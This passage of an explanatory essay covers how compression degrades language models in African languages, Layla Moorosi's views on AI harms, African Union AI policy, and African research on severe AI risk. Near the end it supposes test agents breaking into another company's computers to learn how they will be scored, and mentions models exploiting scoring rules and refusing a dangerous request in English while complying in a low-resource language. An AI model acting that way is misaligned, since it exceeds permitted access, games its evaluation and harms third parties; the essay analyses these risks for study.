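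There is now direct evidence on African languages. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) compressed Llama 3.1 8B to four bits and tested it on ten languages, seven of them African, including Sesotho, the main language of Lesotho. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text.

Many quantization methods use a small sample of text, the calibration set, to decide how to round the weights. GPTQ, for example, rounds a few weights at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel out the error on that sample. The sample is usually in English, so the method limits errors best in English. The table shows how much quantization raised perplexity, calculated from the figures of Chimoto and colleagues.

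| Language | Simple rounding | GPTQ, English sample | GPTQ, ten-language sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| Swahili | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| Sesotho | 32% | 62% | 18% |
| Igbo | 33% | 66% | 27% |
| Hausa | 42% | 73% | 30% |

With the ten-language sample, Swahili did about as well as English, and English did no worse than before. Much of the harm to African languages therefore came from the choice of calibration sample, which developers can easily change. A sample in the right language is not always enough, though. When the team calibrated GPTQ only on Swahili, the compressed model did worse even in Swahili than with the English sample.

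Another method, AWQ, scales up the most important weights before rounding so that they lose less precision. AWQ with an English sample gave lower perplexity than the original model in six of the seven African languages, including 24 per cent lower in isiZulu. Compression rarely improves a model that much, so the team may have tested the two versions under slightly different conditions.

Swahili also fared badly in question-answering tests. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), Mohammad Wathiq Soualhi, an independent researcher, tested four small models of the kind that could run on a phone, compressing them with a 4-bit method that uses no calibration sample. Accuracy fell by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points in Swahili and by at most 5.4 in English. The effect on Yoruba is harder to judge because several of its scores were near or below chance before compression, which left them little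 room to fall.

Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of a Qwen model and asked it questions without answer choices. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Yet the pruned model could often still pick the right answer from a list. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the Swahili loss from 23.5 to 5.5 points on a fixed set of questions, so Wen and colleagues concluded that pruning often makes an answer harder to produce without erasing it.

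Heavier compression can worsen a model's performance even more in Arabic, which is widely spoken in North Africa. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026), storing a model's weights in three bits each multiplied its perplexity by 1.35 in English and 4.37 in Arabic. A correction trained for each language recovered 70 to 83 per cent of the loss in languages with non-Latin scripts.

Other recent results are more reassuring. *UniComp* (2026) found that compression hurt other languages more than English, but found no consistent extra loss for languages with little training data. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compared the damage in English and other languages across 40 combinations of task and compressed model. Only nine showed a significant difference, always with more damage in the other languages, and eight of those nine came from one task. That task was partly biased towards English, because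 one way to fail was to leave an opening phrase untranslated.

These later studies support the 2020 paper's advice to check each group after compression more strongly than its claim that compression consistently amplifies bias. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the method, the calibration data and the test. Even a fix aimed at fairness can make results worse for some groups. In *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), balancing the languages in the calibration data improved one pruned Llama model's Hindi and Marathi but made its Tamil much worse.

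The 2020 experiment used no African data, so applying its results to African users is an inference. It is reasonable because people with cheap phones are more likely to depend on compressed models, and in the tests above, compression reduced performance more in several of their languages than in English. But those tests used standard texts and questions, and did not measure how compressed models affect people using them on their own phones. A developer of a Sesotho health app would need to test the compressed version with open questions in Sesotho, because neither the original model's score nor an average across languages would reveal the errors that compression adds in Sesotho.

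## What Moorosi says about AI harms, African priorities and AI risk

Moorosi gave her broader view of errors like these in 2021, when she was still at Google. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had invited her to the first Sparks! forum that September, where about fifty specialists were to discuss the future of AI. Her best-known remarks come from a podcast and a magazine article that accompanied the forum.

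### The amplification claim

CERN's page for the podcast episode *#5 Ethical AI* quotes Moorosi on four harms that existed before AI: privacy violations, false accusations of crime, misdiagnosis and false news. "What AI has done," she said, "is amplify all this, and make it bigger." In *Forging the future of AI*, a CERN Courier article, Rayner (2021) quotes her as saying that what people call the ground truth is "a system that is full of errors".

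The second remark helps explain the first. Police arrest records, for example, show whom officers stopped as well as who committed crimes. A model trained on these records as ground truth learns both patterns and can't tell them apart. A police force that follows its predictions will send more officers to the same streets and make more arrests there, and the new records will then seem to confirm the old ones.

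A shared model can also make a mistake harder to escape. Suppose that five banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the people who would repay a loan. If the banks' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse such a person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10, even though each bank is as accurate as before. Human loan officers often share prejudices, so the real difference would be smaller.

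Moorosi did not say how much AI enlarges each harm, and the claim fits some of them better than others. It fits false news well, because one person with a text generator can produce as much as a whole office once did. It also fits false accusation, because a face recognition system that wrongly matches one face in 100,000 will return about 100 innocent people from a database of ten million.

The claim is weakest for misdiagnosis. A program that makes fewer mistakes than the local clinicians reduces misdiagnosis overall, even if it serves one group worse than another. In a place with no clinician, the alternative may be no diagnosis. Showing that AI has increased this harm would require comparing its errors with the errors patients would face without it.

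S. Matthew Liao, a New York University philosopher who debated with Moorosi in the episode, focused on what everyone is owed rather than on her concern, where bad decisions come from. Rayner quoted Liao appealing to the human rights framework, which sets "a basic minimum" that everyone must have. Such rights protect people whose harm would not show up in an average. For example, someone wrongly accused of a crime has the right to challenge the evidence, however accurate the system is for everyone else.

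But a right is hard to use without the kind of work Moorosi does. The accused person may never learn that a program made the match, or that its training data contained few people who looked like them. In the episode, Liao warned of a related weakness, that companies may engage in "ethics washing" by listing ethical principles that sound good but "don't have any bite".

### African priorities and the African Union strategy

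In an interview with MIT Technology Review at the 2025 Indaba in Kigali, Moorosi said that national AI strategies should reflect African priorities such as labour protections, mineral rights and safeguards against exploitation. She also wanted African industries to adopt products built in Africa.

Labour and minerals belong in an AI strategy because the industry depends on both. The Centre for Social Policy Studies (CSPS) at the University of Ghana organised a webinar that linked AI to cobalt and coltan mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and to data annotation centres in Kenya. It also covered electronic waste at sites such as Agbogbloshie in Ghana. Annotators write many of the labels that developers use as ground truth, so their working conditions can affect accuracy. Someone who has to label hundreds of images an hour will probably make more mistakes.

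The African Union has its own plan, the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which it launched in August 2024. According to Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, the Union proposes to speed up the adoption of AI in the public sector and in areas such as agriculture, education and health. cherylannes, in *Africa's Artificial Intelligence Policy Response in a World Dominated by Big Tech*, a newsletter article, summarised its five main areas:

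- using AI to improve livelihoods, public services and private companies' competitiveness
- addressing risks, especially to human rights, gender equality and inclusion
- strengthening infrastructure
- building regional and global partnerships
- encouraging public and private investment

Moorosi's priorities overlap with this list most clearly on risk. Safeguards against exploitation fit easily under human rights, and labour protections could too. Mineral rights are not among the five headings, but a government could raise them when negotiating investment or partnerships.

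Moorosi and the Union differ more over what counts as success. A health ministry that buys a foreign diagnostic system for every clinic speeds up adoption, as the Union wants, but does nothing for African developers. Moorosi's preference for African products would give those developers income and users to learn from, but patients could get a worse tool if the local one is not ready. Her case is strongest where local developers have an advantage, such as better data in African languages.

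Most governments have not got far enough to face this choice. Only 16 African countries had launched national AI strategies by July 2025, according to cherylannes. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored 20 countries on twelve points, including funding, legal grounding and monitoring. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or ways to monitor progress. A labour protection in a strategy with no law behind it has the same defect as the corporate principles Liao complained about.

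In the Kigali interview, Moorosi also acknowledged a tension within the Indaba. She said that for many attendees, the "main prize" is a job at a technology company or a place on a PhD programme. Both are sensible ambitions, and the conference gives people a rare chance to meet recruiters and supervisors. But if the best researchers join foreign companies or universities, African industries will have fewer local products to adopt. Moorosi's own career shows the effect can be mixed, since she stayed in Africa while working for Google.

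### Catastrophic risk and the 2023 pause letter

Moorosi appears to have made no public statement about catastrophic AI risk, and her profile at DAIR does not mention the subject.

The closest thing in the public record to a statement of Moorosi's view on AI risk comes from 2021, when the organisers of Sparks! asked participants when AI would reach human level. Rayner reported answers that included between 2050 and 2100, with 90 per cent confidence, and some time after 2040, with 99 per cent confidence. Another participant called it "delightfully the wrong question". Rayner did not say who gave which answer, and a predicted date for human-level AI would not show whether the person thought it would be dangerous.

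Some of her colleagues have been much more explicit. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A few days later, Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, published a reply.

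They argued that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected harms already happening, such as worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, these harms came from the decisions of people and corporations, so regulators should require companies to disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what they build. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media.

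This was their view and not necessarily Moorosi's. She did not sign the reply, but only people who had written the earlier paper did, so the absence of her signature doesn't suggest that she disagreed. The Kigali interview shows that she shares their concern about exploited workers, but she is not known to have made their further claim that attention to extreme risk is a distraction.

### African arguments for attending to severe risk

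Some African researchers think the continent has particular reasons to worry about severe risk from AI. Cecil Abungu and other colleagues had earlier argued that countries in the Global South need to care about highly capable AI. In a 2026 paper, Ireri and colleagues, including Abungu, examined how researchers should test for such risks. Most of the team worked at African organisations, including the ILINA Program and an AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town.

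They first noted that developers mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, under Western conditions. A result from a well-equipped hospital may not hold in a clinic with unreliable electricity. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable power, and about 1 per cent of the world's health data comes from African countries. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

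Ireri and colleagues defined critical harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or of hundreds within weeks, or losses equal to 5 per cent of a country's annual GDP. They set these thresholds by looking at recent disasters in Africa, including the killing of hundreds of civilians in about a day at Axum, Ethiopia, in 2020, and at least 3,000 deaths over five months in Côte d'Ivoire after the 2010 election.

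They chose a share of GDP because the leading AI companies use a fixed threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, and a loss that large would ruin most African economies. A loss of $200 billion is about 6 per cent of GDP in the United Kingdom but more than 150 per cent in Kenya. Under the 5 per cent rule, the threshold is about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa.

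Oddly, the rule would give any country with a GDP above $20 billion, including Kenya, a higher dollar threshold than California, whose 2025 law on frontier AI sets it at $1 billion. The threshold for deaths is also the same regardless of population, though two thousand deaths would be a far greater disaster in São Tomé and Príncipe, which has under a quarter of a million people, than in Nigeria.

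The paper also uses the word "amplification", but more strictly than Moorosi does. For Ireri and colleagues, AI amplifies a danger only if the harm would not have crossed the threshold without AI. They also require the harm to be sudden, so a thousand deaths over a decade would not count as a severe risk, even if AI caused them all. They reason that societies can usually adapt to slow damage.

Much of what Moorosi described falls outside this definition. Wrongful arrests and missed diagnoses tend to happen one at a time, over years, and they happened before AI. An evaluator using only the severe-risk test could pass a clinical system that slowly harms thousands of patients, so a health ministry would have to test for slow harm as well as severe risks. Ireri and colleagues accepted this limit because they regarded slow damage as a different problem that needs other methods.

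The two meanings are closest in the case of false news. Ireri and colleagues considered a model that writes incitement to match local ethnic or political divisions. People without internet access could still hear it on the radio, receive it by text message or learn of it from neighbours, and there would be few fact-checkers to correct it. The old harm Moorosi describes would then become a cause of mass killing. It would be difficult to prove that AI was necessary, though, because radio stations helped to incite the 1994 genocide in Rwanda without it.

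The team recommended several ways to study such dangers. The easiest is to start from similar past events and adjust for what AI changes, which takes little more than desk research. Researchers can also ask AI specialists to estimate what a model could do, and local health officials or conflict analysts to estimate what would happen if someone used it to do that. A third method, which needs more resources, is to trace how control over a system might fail. For example, if a power cut or a slow connection could prevent a supervisor from stopping an AI agent, its designers should make it fail safely without a person watching.

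Ireri and colleagues concluded that misalignment, where a model pursues something other than what people intended, takes no special form in Africa. Developers everywhere use the same training methods and network designs, so a model that learns to exploit its scoring rule will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London". But African languages and conditions may expose faults that Western tests miss. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in English and comply in a language with little training data. This is a good reason to test models in African languages, especially since compressing models makes them worse at some of these languages.

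As of 2025, African countries had teams that respond to computer security incidents but no dedicated AI safety institute. Researchers have proposed creating one, along with tests in more than 25 African languages and an annual African Union forum on AI safety.

### Arora's objection

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, objects that the Global South has too much to lose from pessimism about technology. Being wary of a new tool may deprive people without good schools and hospitals of their best chance of getting help, while those who already have them lose little. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage. If an AI system can safely do some of these health workers' tasks, delaying it will lead to preventable deaths.

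This is a strong argument against general gloom, whether about present harms or future catastrophe. It is a weaker argument against testing, since a patient gains nothing from a system that fails in their language. Poor countries are also less able to absorb harm from AI. Kenya has about $10 billion in foreign reserves, so a large AI disaster would be even harder for it to bear than missing the benefits. Moorosi's own proposals are not especially pessimistic. She wants African industries to use more African technology, and objects to the terms on which others exploit the continent's workers and minerals.

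### A hard case for the amplification claim

Moorosi's claim is harder to apply when AI agents do damage that nobody asked for. For example, a developer might test hundreds of agents on a cybersecurity task, and the agents might break into another company's computers to find out how the developer will score them.

In one sense, this break-in would be an old harm on a larger scale. People have broken into computers for decades, and AI would let hundreds of intruders work together. If nobody died and the losses were small, the break-in would also fall far below the threshold that Ireri and colleagues set for severe risk.

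But the harm in each of Moorosi's four examples existed without AI. If a police force stops using face recognition, its officers will still sometimes accuse the wrong person. In this example, there would be no break-in without the agents, because no person decided to carry one out. Ireri and colleagues treat cases like this separately, as misalignment, because the AI system itself is the source of the danger. They also say that their method, which starts from known harms, can't identify entirely new ones.

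A broad version of the claim is defensible, since employees and students have always broken rules to get a better score. But almost every harm is old when described that generally, so the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Better records and a right of appeal would help a person whom a faulty database wrongly identifies as a criminal, but stopping hundreds of agents from attacking another company would take stronger isolation and closer monitoring during the test.

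Such a case would also be awkward for the argument in the 2023 reply, because the agents would be acting against their developer's intentions. But the demand for corporate accountability would still apply, since the developer built the agents and chose how to test them.
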